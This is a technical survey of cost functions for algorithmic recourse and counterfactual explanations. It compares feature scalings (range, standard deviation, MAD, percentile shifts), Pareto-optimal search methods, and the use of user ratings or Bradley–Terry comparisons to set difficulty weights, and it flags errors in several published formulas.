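- changing one feature by 6 units
- changing two features by 5 units in total
- changing three features by 1 unit in total

The three counterfactuals change one, two and three features, with total changes of 6, 5 and 1. All three are Pareto-optimal in the number of features changed and the total change. With a weight w on each changed feature, their costs are w + 6, 2w + 5 and 3w + 1. Changing two features has a lower cost than changing one only if w is below 1, and a lower cost than changing three only if w is above 4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects the two-feature counterfactual, even for someone who would accept two changes but not three. Minimizing the total change with a limit of two changed features would select it.

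This gap appears when the front, the set of points that the Pareto-optimal answers form, is not convex. Feature counts and the separate regions of a tree can both cause it. It does not arise for l1 and squared l2 under a linear condition. In the toy problem, raising λ from 0.125 produces every compromise between (2, 0) and (1.38, 0.92).

de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, search for the Pareto-optimal set directly. They use three measures:

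- the average change in the numerical features, each divided by its standard deviation
- the largest change in any numerical feature
- the number of features changed, including categorical ones

The published formula for the largest change doesn't divide the changes by anything to put them on a common scale. If the program follows it, a $1,000 change in capital gains counts for far more than 20 extra hours of work, so even with this approach the result depends on the units.

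P²CE searches a grid of possible values, changing one feature at a time and trying smaller changes first. Because none of the three measures can fall as a change grows, it can abandon a branch as soon as an answer it has already found is at least as good on all three. It also abandons a branch if changes to the remaining features seem unable to win approval, which it estimates using SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. A separate outlier detector removes unusual profiles.

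The comparison covered three datasets and two kinds of model, making six cases with 50 people in each. MAPOCAM, which Raimundo co-wrote, is an earlier method that searches for Pareto-optimal answers. DiCE is a popular method that returns a varied set of counterfactuals. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs the answers cover, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The table gives the range of averages across the six cases.

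| Method | Hypervolume | Answers that were outliers | Seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P²CE | 0.39–0.64 | 1–11% | 0.5–9.3 |
| MAPOCAM | 0.41–0.65 | 4–58% | 0.9–119 |
| DiCE | 0.24–0.41 | 20–93% | 0.2–1.0 |

P²CE came close to MAPOCAM's hypervolume in five of the six cases and was usually much faster. Its hypervolume was lower partly because it excludes outliers and because errors in the SHAP estimates can cause it to discard a useful branch. The outlier rates are somewhat biased towards P²CE, since the detector that scored the answers is a stronger version of the one P²CE uses. DiCE's low hypervolume is unsurprising because it is not designed to minimise these three measures.

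One example from the census data shows what the applicant would receive. For an unmarried person who works 30 hours a week and has no degree, P²CE returned three options:

- marry and work 52 hours
- marry and get a degree
- marry, work 36 hours and have capital gains of $7,520

None of these options suits someone who doesn't intend to marry, so a Pareto-optimal set still needs hard constraints. The list also makes sense only if the program treats marriage and a degree, which are yes-or-no features, as numbers. If it treated them as categorical, the option that combines them would involve no numerical change and only two changed features. That option would then be at least as good as the other two on every measure, and they should not be on the list.

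*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) narrows a long list of counterfactuals to one. It pools the answers of several methods and discards those that fail to change the decision or that the person can't carry out. It then removes answers that are not Pareto-optimal, which cuts the remainder by another 83%, and picks one compromise from those left. Any rule for picking it still has to weigh the measures against each other, but by then the actual alternatives are known.

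*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) goes too far in claiming that a multi-objective search ensures that no objective deteriorates, because moving from one Pareto-optimal answer to another improves one objective only by worsening another. The advantage of the search is that the applicant can see this trade-off and decide whether to accept it.

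### Checking a result under several costs

Researchers who need a single cost function can at least test whether their conclusions depend on which one they choose. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *When Bits Break Recourse*, a study of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. A compressed model may be just as accurate as the original and still reject an applicant who followed advice based on the original model. They propose a compression method, CFQ, that trains the compressed model to keep such advice valid.

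Their main results use a weighted l1 cost. On the census data, they repeated the comparison with a weighted l2 cost and with a mixture of the l1 and l2 costs. The baseline is a standard compression method that also varies precision across the model.

| Cost | Advice that fails, baseline | Advice that fails, CFQ | Rise in lowest cost, baseline | Rise in lowest cost, CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted l1 | 12.1% | 6.1% | 16.2% | 7.1% |
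| Weighted l2 | 10.3% | 5.5% | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| Mixed | 11.2% | 5.8% | 15.1% | 6.9% |

CFQ roughly halves both problems under every cost, so its advantage on these data does not come from the choice of norm. The mixed cost adds little evidence, because all four of its figures are midway between the l1 and l2 figures, to within rounding. A stronger test would also vary the weights on individual features, since these can affect which feature people are advised to change.

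An analyst can run the same kind of check for a single applicant by recomputing the advice over a range of coefficients. In the toy problem, λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1 both give (2, 0), so choosing between them doesn't affect the advice. At λ = 0.5, however, the applicant has to change a second feature.

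## Setting weights from the range and spread of each feature

An unweighted cost assigns the same difficulty to a one-unit change in every feature, even though the units are only conventions. The usual remedy is to divide each change by a measure s_d of how much feature d varies in the data, such as its range. This sets the weights to c_d = 1/s_d under l1 and q_dd = 1/s_d² under squared l2.

### The law-school experiment

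Wachter and colleagues used data on law students' race, grade-point average before law school (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT) to show how much the scaling matters. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict a student's average grade in the first year, on a scale where 0 is the average. (They report 941 weights, which would fit three such layers, whereas two would have 521.) For five students, they then searched for the closest record with a predicted grade of 0. Students 1 and 2 had predicted grades above 0, so their counterfactuals are weaker records, which can explain a prediction but are not recourse.

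They ran the search with three costs: unweighted squared l2, squared l2 scaled by the standard deviation, and l1 scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of a feature's values from their median. The table gives the results with race restricted to its two valid codes. Each cell shows the GPA followed by the exam score.

| Student | Actual record | Unweighted squared l2 | Squared l2, standard deviation | l1, MAD |
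|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Students 3 and 4 are black, and all their counterfactuals also change their race to white.

The unweighted cost gives impossible grades, such as −1.6 and 8.4. GPA varies over a few points and exam scores over dozens, but this cost counts a point of either as the same amount of change. Both scaled costs put most of the change into the exam score. The l1 cost doesn't change GPA at all, as expected, since l1 costs tend to change few features.

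The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the network behaves. Under unweighted squared l2, a linear model would change the two features in proportion to their coefficients. The change in GPA is between 2.2 and 2.7 times the change in exam score for all five students, so one GPA point moves the prediction about as much as 2.5 exam points. Student 1 needs a fall worth 5 exam points, which gives the approximate condition

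2.5δ_GPA + δ_LSAT = −5.

Minimising the unweighted squared l2 cost under this condition gives a GPA of 1.4 and an exam score of 38.3, close to the published answer. If the analyst had recorded exam scores in tens of points, the same cost would give a GPA of 3.0 and a score of 34.3, almost exactly the answer that Wachter and colleagues got by scaling. The unweighted l1 cost is even more sensitive to the choice of units. Minimising it would change only GPA with scores in points, and only the exam score with scores in tens of points.

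### Standard deviation or variance

The formula that Wachter and colleagues print for the scaled squared l2 cost, their Equation 6, divides each squared change by the standard deviation of the feature:

E(δ) = Σ δ_d² / s_d.

Dividing the squared change by the standard deviation gives a cost that still depends on the units. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000 and an applicant's income rises by £5,000. The cost is 5²/10 = 2.5 with income in thousands of pounds, and 5,000²/10,000 = 2,500 with income in pounds. Dividing by the variance, s_d², instead gives 0.25 in both cases. The Mahalanobis distance also divides squared changes by the variance when the features are uncorrelated.

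The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. Under the scaled cost, student 2's GPA falls by 0.2 and her exam score by 14.9. With the approximate model above, this result requires GPA to have about 190 times the weight of the exam score. If the printed formula were right, exam scores would have to vary about 190 times as much as GPAs, or more than 100 times as much after allowing for rounding. But among the five students, the range of exam scores is only 23 times the range of GPAs. If the cost is instead divided by the variance, exam scores would have to vary only about 14 times as much as GPAs, which is far more plausible. An analyst who copies the printed formula will still get a cost that changes with the units.

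### Four measures of spread

The range, the standard deviation and the MAD each supply a divisor s_d. A percentile shift works differently. Let Q_d(v) be the share of people whose value of feature d is at most v. The cost of a change is then

|Q_d(x_d) − Q_d(x̄_d)|,

the share of people whom the applicant passes.

Nine people have incomes of 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 34, 40 and 50 thousand pounds. The range is £30,000, the standard deviation is about £9,000 and the MAD is £6,000. The table shows the l1 cost of a rise from £28,000 to £34,000 under each scaling, first with these incomes and then with the highest income replaced by £500,000.

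| Scaling | Highest income £50,000 | Highest income £500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Percentile shift | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Adding one rich person divides the cost of a rise in income by about 16 under the first two scalings, so an optimiser will recommend earning more where it previously recommended something else. A single outlier affects the standard deviation less in a larger dataset. With 9,000 people in the same proportions, it would raise the standard deviation only from 9.0 to 10.3, but it would still multiply the range by 16. Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD to the standard deviation because it is more robust to outliers.

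Under all four scalings, the costs do not depend on the units, so recording income in pounds changes none of them. Recording the logarithm of income changes the costs under every scaling except the percentile shift, which depends only on people's ranks, and taking logarithms leaves these the same. With the MAD, a rise of £6,000 costs 1.00 from any starting income if the data record income itself. If they record its logarithm, the same rise costs 1.35 from £20,000 and 0.84 from £34,000. For a skewed feature such as income, the analyst therefore has to decide whether equal changes in amount or equal percentage changes should cost the same.

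Skew causes a different problem for the percentile shift. The same £6,000 change has a cost of 0.33 from £20,000, where many people have similar incomes, but only 0.11 from £34,000. In the dataset with the outlier, moving from £40,000 to £500,000 also has a cost of 0.11, the same as moving from £28,000 to £30,000. A small change that falls between two neighbouring values in the data has zero cost.

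### Percentile costs for recourse

One of the two percentile costs that Ustun and colleagues propose is the largest percentile shift in any feature, which they use to audit models. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that reversing the decision requires moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. In one audit, the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under a credit model trained without anyone under 35 and 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. Percentile shifts are easier to interpret than Euclidean distances, and they do not depend on the features' units.

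The other cost, for choosing advice, is the total log-percentile shift:

E = Σ log[(1 − Q_d(x_d)) / (1 − Q_d(x̄_d))].

The formula is meant to make a change harder for someone who already has a high value, so that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs more than moving from the 50th to the 55th. As printed, it gives the opposite order. An upward move makes the numerator smaller than the denominator, so the logarithm is negative: −0.69 for the move from 90 to 95 and −0.11 for the move from 50 to 55. An optimiser minimising this cost would select the harder move. Inverting the fraction gives the intended costs of 0.69 and 0.11. Each move that halves the share of people above the applicant then costs 0.69.

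The inverted fraction still gives negative costs for downward moves, such as paying off a debt. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) avoids this by taking absolute values and adding a matching term for the lower end:

E = Σ |log[(1 − Q_d(x_d)) / (1 − Q_d(x̄_d))]| + |log[Q_d(x_d) / Q_d(x̄_d)]|.

With the second term, reducing a debt from the 10th to the 5th percentile costs 0.75, the same as raising an income from the 90th to the 95th. Without it, the debt reduction would cost only 0.05. Moves towards either extreme now have a high cost, which suits features where both very low and very high values are hard to reach. The formula has no finite value for someone who already has the highest value in the data, because 1 − Q_d is zero.

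### When the MAD is zero

If more than half of the people share one value, that value is the median. More than half of the distances from the median are then zero, so the MAD is zero too, and dividing by it is impossible. This happens with features such as capital gains, which are zero for most people.

When a feature's weight is the inverse of its MAD, a change in one person's data can make the cost infinite. Suppose that nine people work 20, 30, 40, 40, 40, 40, 45, 50 and 60 hours a week. The median is 40 and the MAD is 5, so an extra hour costs 0.2. If the person who works 45 hours worked 40 instead, the MAD would fall to zero and the cost of an extra hour would become infinite. The range wouldn't change, and the standard deviation barely would.

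The percentile shift has the opposite problem, because it can assign too low a cost to a large change. If 90% of people have no capital gains, someone with none is already at the 90th percentile, so even a change to the largest gain in the data has a cost of at most 0.1.

Software has to replace a zero MAD with another number. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduces the DiCE library, which scales numerical features from 0 to 1 and by default weights them by the inverse MAD. Its code replaces a zero MAD with 1. A MAD cannot exceed half the range, so every numerical feature with a nonzero MAD has a weight of at least 2, and the feature with the zero MAD gets the lowest weight. In the working-hours example, the scaled feature has a weight of 8 before the fifth person moves to 40 hours. After the move, the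 formula would make the weight infinite, but the replacement makes it 1.

The same problem arises in the law-school data. Race is coded 0 or 1, so its MAD is zero unless the two groups are exactly equal in size. Wachter and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. They must have given race a finite weight, because their unrestricted search under the MAD-weighted cost changed race from 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

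Splitting a feature like capital gains in two is safer. The analyst can count a move between no gains and some gains as a change of category, and scale changes in the amount by its spread among people who have gains.

### The cost of changing category

As a side effect, one-hot coding gives every change of category the same cost, 2 under both l1 and squared l2. If numerical features run from 0 to 1, changing one of them has a cost of at most 1. Moving from renting to living with family therefore has twice the cost of moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. Changing a yes-or-no variable stored in a single column has a cost of only 1, so the cost also depends on how the analyst stores the variable.

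Dividing each one-hot column by its standard deviation makes the cost depend on how common the categories are. A column in which a share p of people have a 1 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Suppose that 50% of applicants rent, 45% own their home and 5% live with family. The l1 cost for a tenant is then 4.0 to become an owner and 6.6 to move in with family. Moving in with family has the higher cost because that category is rarer, although for many tenants it is much easier than buying a home.

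Mothilal and colleagues reject distances based on frequency because a change can be hard even when the new category is common. Their example is getting a new degree. They instead use a cost of 1 for any change of category and 0 for none, which is simpler but also ignores this difficulty, since a new degree has the same cost as a new occupation.

They also average the numerical and categorical costs separately. If the two averages are then added, the number of features of each type affects the advice. Their version of the census data has two numerical features and six categorical ones, so averaging divides each numerical cost by 2 and each categorical cost by 6. Adding more categorical features would lower the cost of every change of category.

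The Gower distance avoids this by averaging over all the features together. Like MACE, it divides a numerical change by the feature's range and counts a change of category as 1. Versions differ in which features they treat as categories. *MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2021) includes discrete and ordinal features, so adding one dependant has the same cost as adding five. *CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021) applies the 0-or-1 cost only to categorical features.

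An example from Rasouli and Yu shows how the two kinds of cost interact. They searched the census data for a counterfactual with a small Gower distance and few changed features, without yet requiring it to be realistic. For a divorced saleswoman with no capital gains, the search returned a capital gain of $7,688 and no other change. The largest gain in the census data is $99,999, so this change costs about 0.08 before averaging, while a new occupation or a higher level of education would cost 1. A few very large gains widen the range so much that a gain most people could not obtain counts as the smallest change.

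Learned distances, such as those of Van Looveren and Klaise, assign lower costs to some changes of category than to others. For example, if the model approves homeowners and people living with family at similar rates, a distance based on predictions puts those two categories close together. This helps an optimiser move between categories, but it is a poor measure of effort. It assigns the highest costs to changes between categories that the model treats very differently, which are the changes that would help an applicant most. Distances inferred from the other features have a milder version of this problem. Nurses and pharmacists may have similar incomes, hours and education, but a nurse who wants to become a pharmacist still needs another degree.

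### Spread across people and difficulty for one person

The main objection to all these scalings, which also applies to the Mahalanobis cost, is that differences between people do not show how hard it is for one person to change. DiCE's documentation contains a clear example.

DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* scales age and weekly working hours in the census data to run from 0 to 1, then computes their inverse-MAD weights. If a change of category costs 1, the weight is about 7 on age and about 21 on hours. Ages run from 17 to 90 and hours from 1 to 99, so one year of age costs about 7/73 = 0.10 and one weekly hour costs about 21/98 = 0.21.

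Suppose the model would approve an applicant if she worked two more hours a week or were four years older. The extra hours cost 0.43 and the extra years cost 0.38, so the lowest-cost advice is to wait four years. DiCE's documentation acknowledges that the weights may sound odd, since people cannot change their age, and explains that ages vary more than working hours do.

A hard constraint on age would remove this piece of advice, but the weights would still rest on the assumption that a feature with a large spread is easy to change. A large spread would indicate an easy change if people differed mainly by choice. But ages differ because people were born in different years, and incomes differ partly because of schooling, health and where people live, much of which an applicant cannot change before she next applies for a loan.

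The second experiment of Wachter and colleagues raises a similar difficulty. They trained a network to predict the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage and used the MAD-weighted l1 cost to find changes that would give a risk score of 0.5. All three explanations they print change the woman's insulin level two hours after a test, and two change nothing else. The explanations are short and readable, but an insulin level is a measurement, and its spread among patients doesn't show how hard it would be for a woman to change her own.

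Weights based on spread also change when the population does. If a bank starts to serve a wealthier district and the MAD of its customers' incomes doubles, the cost function halves the cost it assigns to a £1,000 rise for every existing applicant, even though nothing in their lives has changed. Ustun and colleagues explicitly state the corresponding assumption about percentiles, which is that a change of one percentile is by default equally hard for every feature.

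The people who propose these scalings mostly describe them as only defaults. Wachter and colleagues call the MAD-weighted cost "a sensible first choice" and say that analysts should refine it for the subject and the task. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert could state how hard each feature is to change relative to a baseline feature. Mothilal and colleagues say that users would ideally enter their own preferences, and their software accepts a weight for each feature.

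This seems a fair defence of having a default. Some scaling is better than none, as the GPA of 8.4 shows, and an analyst who knows nothing about the applicants has little else to use. The choice of default also matters, because equal weights are no more neutral than any others. In DiCE's documentation, replacing the inverse-MAD weights with equal weights of 1, which amounts to scaling by the range, pushes age and working hours to their extreme values in most of the resulting counterfactuals.

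Wachter and colleagues point out that a person may also want to use counterfactuals to check her record for mistakes that affected the decision, and effort is the wrong standard for this use. They assume the mistakes are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially with the size of the error. The most likely set of errors is then the one with the lowest weighted l1 cost. This supports l1, but the change in each feature should be divided by the typical size of a recording error in that feature, not by the population MAD. For example, ages vary widely between people, but a bank that copies dates of birth from passports will rarely get them wrong.

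### What benchmarks and methods use in 2026

The cost functions in common use have changed little in recent years. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) lists l1 or l2 distance, the log-percentile shift and costs learned from people's comparisons as common choices. Current evaluations mostly use l1 or l2 distance, with the scaling chosen during data preparation.

Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *Recourse Bench*, compare 27 methods on four datasets. They scale every numerical feature by its range, code categories as one-hot columns, and report the unweighted l2 distance and the number of changed columns. Switching from one category to another therefore has an l2 distance of √2 (about 1.41) and counts as two changed columns, while moving a numerical feature across its whole range has a distance of 1 and counts as one.

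The l2 distance can favor changing many features over changing one. In Ahmed and colleagues' results for one credit dataset with a linear model, the method PROBE changed all 20 columns at a mean distance of 0.199, while CoGS changed one column at a mean distance of 0.331. PROBE is clearly better by l2 distance, but an applicant would probably rather change one thing than 20. Ahmed and colleagues report both the distance and the number of columns changed, so readers can see this conflict, and they argue that no single method is best. They do not report how the rankings would change with another scaling.

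Other researchers use the MAD to score methods. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, build their method on a weighted sum of the plain l1 distance and the number of changed features. They then score closeness with a MAD-weighted l1 distance, following the benchmark they adopt. On the census data, their most plausible counterfactuals had a mean distance of 13.6, against 28.3 for DiCE and 6.5 for MIO, which minimises distance directly. The gap between 13.6 and 6.5 arises partly because Sabu and colleagues deliberately accept longer distances to get more realistic and varied advice. It may also arise partly because the search and the score weight the features differently.

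P²CE, also from 2026, scales its average change by standard deviation. These three current papers each scale by a different measure of spread, so the distances they report are not comparable.

Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) state in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked the popular cost functions, either computationally or with people. They tested whether these functions meet minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. The cost functions that performed best were fitted to comparisons of difficulty, many of which language models made instead of people.

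## Turning judgements of difficulty into feature weights

Dividing a change by the range of its feature removes the units, but it takes no account of how hard the change is for the applicant. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* adds a second factor for this purpose:

E(δ) = Σ w_d |δ_d| / range_d.

The fraction is the share of the feature's range that the change covers, and w_d is the person's perceived difficulty. If w_d is 2 for income and 1 for loan amount, crossing the whole range of incomes is twice as hard as crossing the whole range of loan amounts.

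The two factors still depend on each other. If an outlier makes the range of incomes ten times as wide, the weight on income must be ten times as large to keep the costs the same. Anyone who supplies a weight therefore needs to know which range goes with it.

### Direct ratings

The simplest way to get w_d is to ask the applicant. *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) lets her rate how difficult each feature is to change on a six-level scale, and multiplies the feature's cost by a weight based on her rating.

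| Rating | Very easy | Easy | Neutral | Hard | Very hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | None (the feature cannot change) |

The method works on models that add up a score for each feature, plus scores for some pairs of features. These models divide each feature's values into intervals, so the output changes only when a value crosses into another interval. For each interval, the program computes the base cost of moving to the nearest value inside it and applies the multiplier. The base cost of a numerical change is |δ_d| divided by the MAD, not by the range. For a categorical feature, it is the share of people outside the new category, so moving to a common category costs less. The program then picks at most one new interval per feature, choosing the lowest-cost combination that makes the total score high enough.

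Ratings can correct bad default weights. In the census example, the MAD weights gave waiting four years a slightly lower cost than working two extra hours a week. Rating working hours as "easy" reverses this order, and rating age as "impossible" rules out waiting. But for a feature rated "neutral", the MAD is still the measure of difficulty.

Applicants rate each feature as a whole, so they can't rate moving in with family as easier than buying a home. They can deal with this by limiting the values they will accept, and they can also cap the number of changed features. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical applicant whose first plan cuts her loan from $15,000 to $9,000 and makes two other changes. She rules out any loan below $12,000 and allows at most two changes. She also marks home ownership as very easy to change, with "mortgage" as the only acceptable value, because she is about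 to move into a home she has bought. One of her new plans changes her home ownership to "mortgage" and lowers the loan by only about $200.

Wang and colleagues chose the multipliers because, on six datasets, they affected the solutions noticeably and to a degree that seemed appropriate. They are settings for steering an optimiser, and nobody has measured whether "very hard" is five times as hard as "hard". Their effect also depends on the model. In the toy problem with equal base costs, rating feature 1 as "hard" changes the l1 advice from (2, 0) to (0, 3), because the multiplier exceeds the threshold of 1.5. If feature 2 added only 1 point per unit, the threshold would be 3, so only a "very hard" rating would change the advice.

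Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, make the conversion from ratings to weights explicit. The user marks the features she cannot change, then ranks or scores the rest from 1 (easiest) to s_max. A feature with score s gets the weight

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((s − 1)/(s_max − 1))^α.

The designer chooses α, and this choice can change the recommendation even when the user's ranking stays the same. Suppose that a user ranks four features and the weights run from 1 to 7. Her second-easiest feature gets a weight of 1.67 with α = 2, 3 with α = 1, and 4.46 with α = 0.5. If that feature adds 2.5 points per unit and the easiest one adds 1, the recommendation that minimises an l1 cost is to change the second-easiest feature with α = 2 and the easiest with α = 1 or 0.5.

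Budde and colleagues sampled the preferences in their experiments at random instead of collecting them from people. On semi-synthetic loan data with four changeable features, a fast neural solver that did not use the rankings gave 85% of people a recommendation to change a feature they least wanted to change. With weights based on the rankings, this share fell to 3–4%. A slower search, which used the true causal equations and allowed only plausible profiles, improved less, from 61% to between 39% and 49%.

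Weights discourage a change without ruling it out, which matters when the change is impossible. The slower search found recourse for 96% of people when all four features could change, 54% when each person could change only two, and 22% when each could change only one. A form that lets people rate a change "very hard" but not "impossible" will therefore make recourse look more available than it is.

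In *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, 2023), the user divides 100% of the cost among the numerical features, for example 80% to a shorter loan and 20% to a smaller one. She can also set bounds on values and rank the categorical features. The shares represent how she wants to split the burden, while a separate percentile-based cost measures the difficulty of each step.

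A feature's share of the change can't serve directly as its weight. An l1 cost usually puts the whole change on one feature, whatever the weights. A squared l2 cost can produce an 80/20 split in the toy problem, with q = (11.25, 20), but these weights depend on the model's coefficients. If the bank retrained its model, the analyst would have to change the weights to keep the same split, even though nothing had changed for the applicant. Yetukuri and colleagues instead build up the change in small random steps, favouring features with a high share and a low step cost, but this doesn't guarantee the requested split.

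### Weights from predictive importance

Some feature weights in the literature look like difficulty weights but don't measure how hard a feature is to change. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues, 2018) multiplies each MAD-scaled change by a weight θ_d. One version of θ favours features that differ strongly between approved and rejected applicants, as measured by the ANOVA F-value. The other favours features in which the applicant differs from her nearest approved neighbours.

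The weights were meant to make explanations shorter. In counterfactuals for 5,000 home-equity credit applications with 22 features, importance weights reduced the number of changed features by 11.2% on average across four models. The mean number of changes fell from 4.86 to 3.95 for logistic regression, but only from 1.50 to 1.49 for gradient-boosted trees. The neighbour weights had a smaller effect.

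One problem with using importance to measure difficulty is that the search already takes importance into account. The condition 3δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 6 already favours feature 1, because each unit of change in that feature adds more points. Suppose the applicant's true l1 costs are (2, 1). Her best change is then (0, 3), which costs 3. Weights inversely proportional to importance, (1/3, 1/2), favour feature 1 a second time and lead to (2, 0), which costs her 4.

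An important feature may also be impossible to change. Mc Grath and colleagues point out that the number of missed payments in the last six months is historical and fixed, yet such a feature could easily be among the most predictive. The neighbour weights may favour more achievable changes, but they still rely on differences between people.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons avoid asking anyone for a number. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking which of two features is easier to change, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the answers. This model comes from the ranking of competitors. It gives each feature f a parameter β_f, and the probability that a person calls f easier than g is

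p = e^(β_f) / (e^(β_f) + e^(β_g)).

The odds are therefore e^(β_f − β_g) to 1. If people call loan amount easier to change than income in 75 of 100 answers, the odds are 3 to 1, and the difference in β is ln 3, or about 1.10. If they call income easier than education in 80 of 100, the odds are 4 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 12 to 1, or 92%, that a person will call loan amount easier than education, so the survey doesn't have to include every pair. When it does include such a pair, the counts will rarely match the prediction exactly, and the usual estimate is the set of β values that makes all the answers together most probable.

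This estimate has no finite value if one feature wins every comparison, because a larger β always fits better (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). A prior that favours moderate values makes the estimate finite, but a prior that is flat over all values doesn't, because it leaves the most probable β unchanged.

Rawal and Lakkaraju use the method in two papers, with opposite sign conventions. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), p is the probability that a feature is harder to change, and the feature's cost is β. In their 2024 paper, p is the probability that a feature is easier to change, and its cost is −β. Combining one paper's formula with the other's cost would give the hardest features the lowest costs.

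There are two reasons to doubt that β measures difficulty. First, it depends on how consistently people answer, not on how large the difference in difficulty is. Nearly everyone would agree that saving £100 is easier than saving £110, so the two would get very different β values despite taking almost the same effort. Second, pooling answers hides differences between people. If half of the applicants could easily move house but not earn more, and the other half could easily earn more but not move, the answers would split evenly and both features would get the same β, which suits neither group. *GLOBE-CE* makes the related criticism that fixed Bradley–Terry costs ignore the properties of the end user. *Designing User-Centric Metrics* avoids pooling by fitting a separate model for each person.

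### Why a ranking of features is not enough

The 2024 paper proves that people's ranking of features by difficulty can't always settle which of two recourses is easier, so the analyst sometimes needs numbers too. In the paper's example, one option changes loan amount and age, and the other changes address and income. The paper computes the probability that the first option is easier by averaging p over the four pairs that take one feature from each option.

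The table uses the strengths e^β of loan amount, address, income and age, in that order. Both sets of strengths rank the features identically.

| Comparison | Strengths (10, 3, 2, 1) | Strengths (10, 9, 8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount easier than address | 10/13 = 0.77 | 10/19 = 0.53 |
| Loan amount easier than income | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Age easier than address | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
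| Age easier than income | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The first option is easier with the first set of strengths and harder with the second, so the ranking alone doesn't decide.

The averaging rule is doubtful because adding a required change can make a recourse look easier. If two recourses each change one feature of strength 2, each has a probability of 0.5 of being the easier one. If the second must also change a feature of strength 10, its probability rises to (0.5 + 0.83)/2 = 0.67. This conflicts with Ustun and colleagues' rule that a larger action should never cost less.

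But the conclusion holds without the averaging rule. Suppose that four features cost 1, 2, 3 and 3.5. Changing the first and last features costs 4.5, less than the 5 for changing the middle two. If the last feature costs 10 instead, the ranking of the features is the same, but changing the first and last now costs 11, more than changing the middle two.

### Simulated answers

The evidence for the method in both papers comes from simulated answers. Neither paper surveyed people about how hard features are to change.

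For the 2024 paper, Rawal and Lakkaraju drew β values between 0 and 1 for sets of 5 to 20 features, generated comparisons from the model, and estimated β from them. The error fell as the number of comparisons grew. This shows that the estimation works when people answer exactly as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether they do. The range of β also makes the simulated people unusually undecided, because even the easiest possible feature is judged easier than the hardest only 73% of the time.

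Rawal and Lakkaraju also simulated comparisons between whole recourses, which people may find more natural to judge. If a person prefers one recourse, the method records each of its features as easier to change than each feature of the other. In the example above, with strengths (10, 3, 2, 1), preferring the first option produces four records. Two of them, which rank age as easier to change than address and income, are probably wrong. Rawal and Lakkaraju report that the method still recovered the β values in a simulation with 20 features, and they leave a proof for future work.

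For their experiments with AReS, a method that summarises recourse for whole groups, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) drew a random probability for each pair of features. Such probabilities need not fit any Bradley–Terry model. If each feature of a pair is equally likely to be the harder one, a quarter of all triples are circular, with A harder than B, B harder than C, and C harder than A. AReS had the lowest average feature cost in all nine comparisons in the main results, but because the probabilities were random, these costs do not represent anyone's effort.

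### From β to a weight

A more basic problem with turning β values into weights is that the probabilities depend only on differences between β values. Adding the same constant to every β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the survey cannot determine this constant, but the advice can depend on it.

With three features and β = (−3, −1, −1), the weights −β are (3, 1, 1). If the applicant can either change feature 1 across its whole range or change both features 2 and 3 across theirs, the first option costs 3 and the second costs 2. Subtracting 2 from every β gives weights of (5, 3, 3), which fit the survey equally well. The first option now costs 5 and the second costs 6, so the advice switches from the second option to the first.

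A larger constant also brings the weights closer together in relative terms. Adding 100 to each gives 103, 101 and 101, which is almost the same as having no difficulty weights. The arbitrary constant therefore controls how much influence the survey has.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics* sets w = −β and scales the weights to add up to 1. The two sets of weights then become (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.45, 0.27, 0.27), which still lead to opposite advice.

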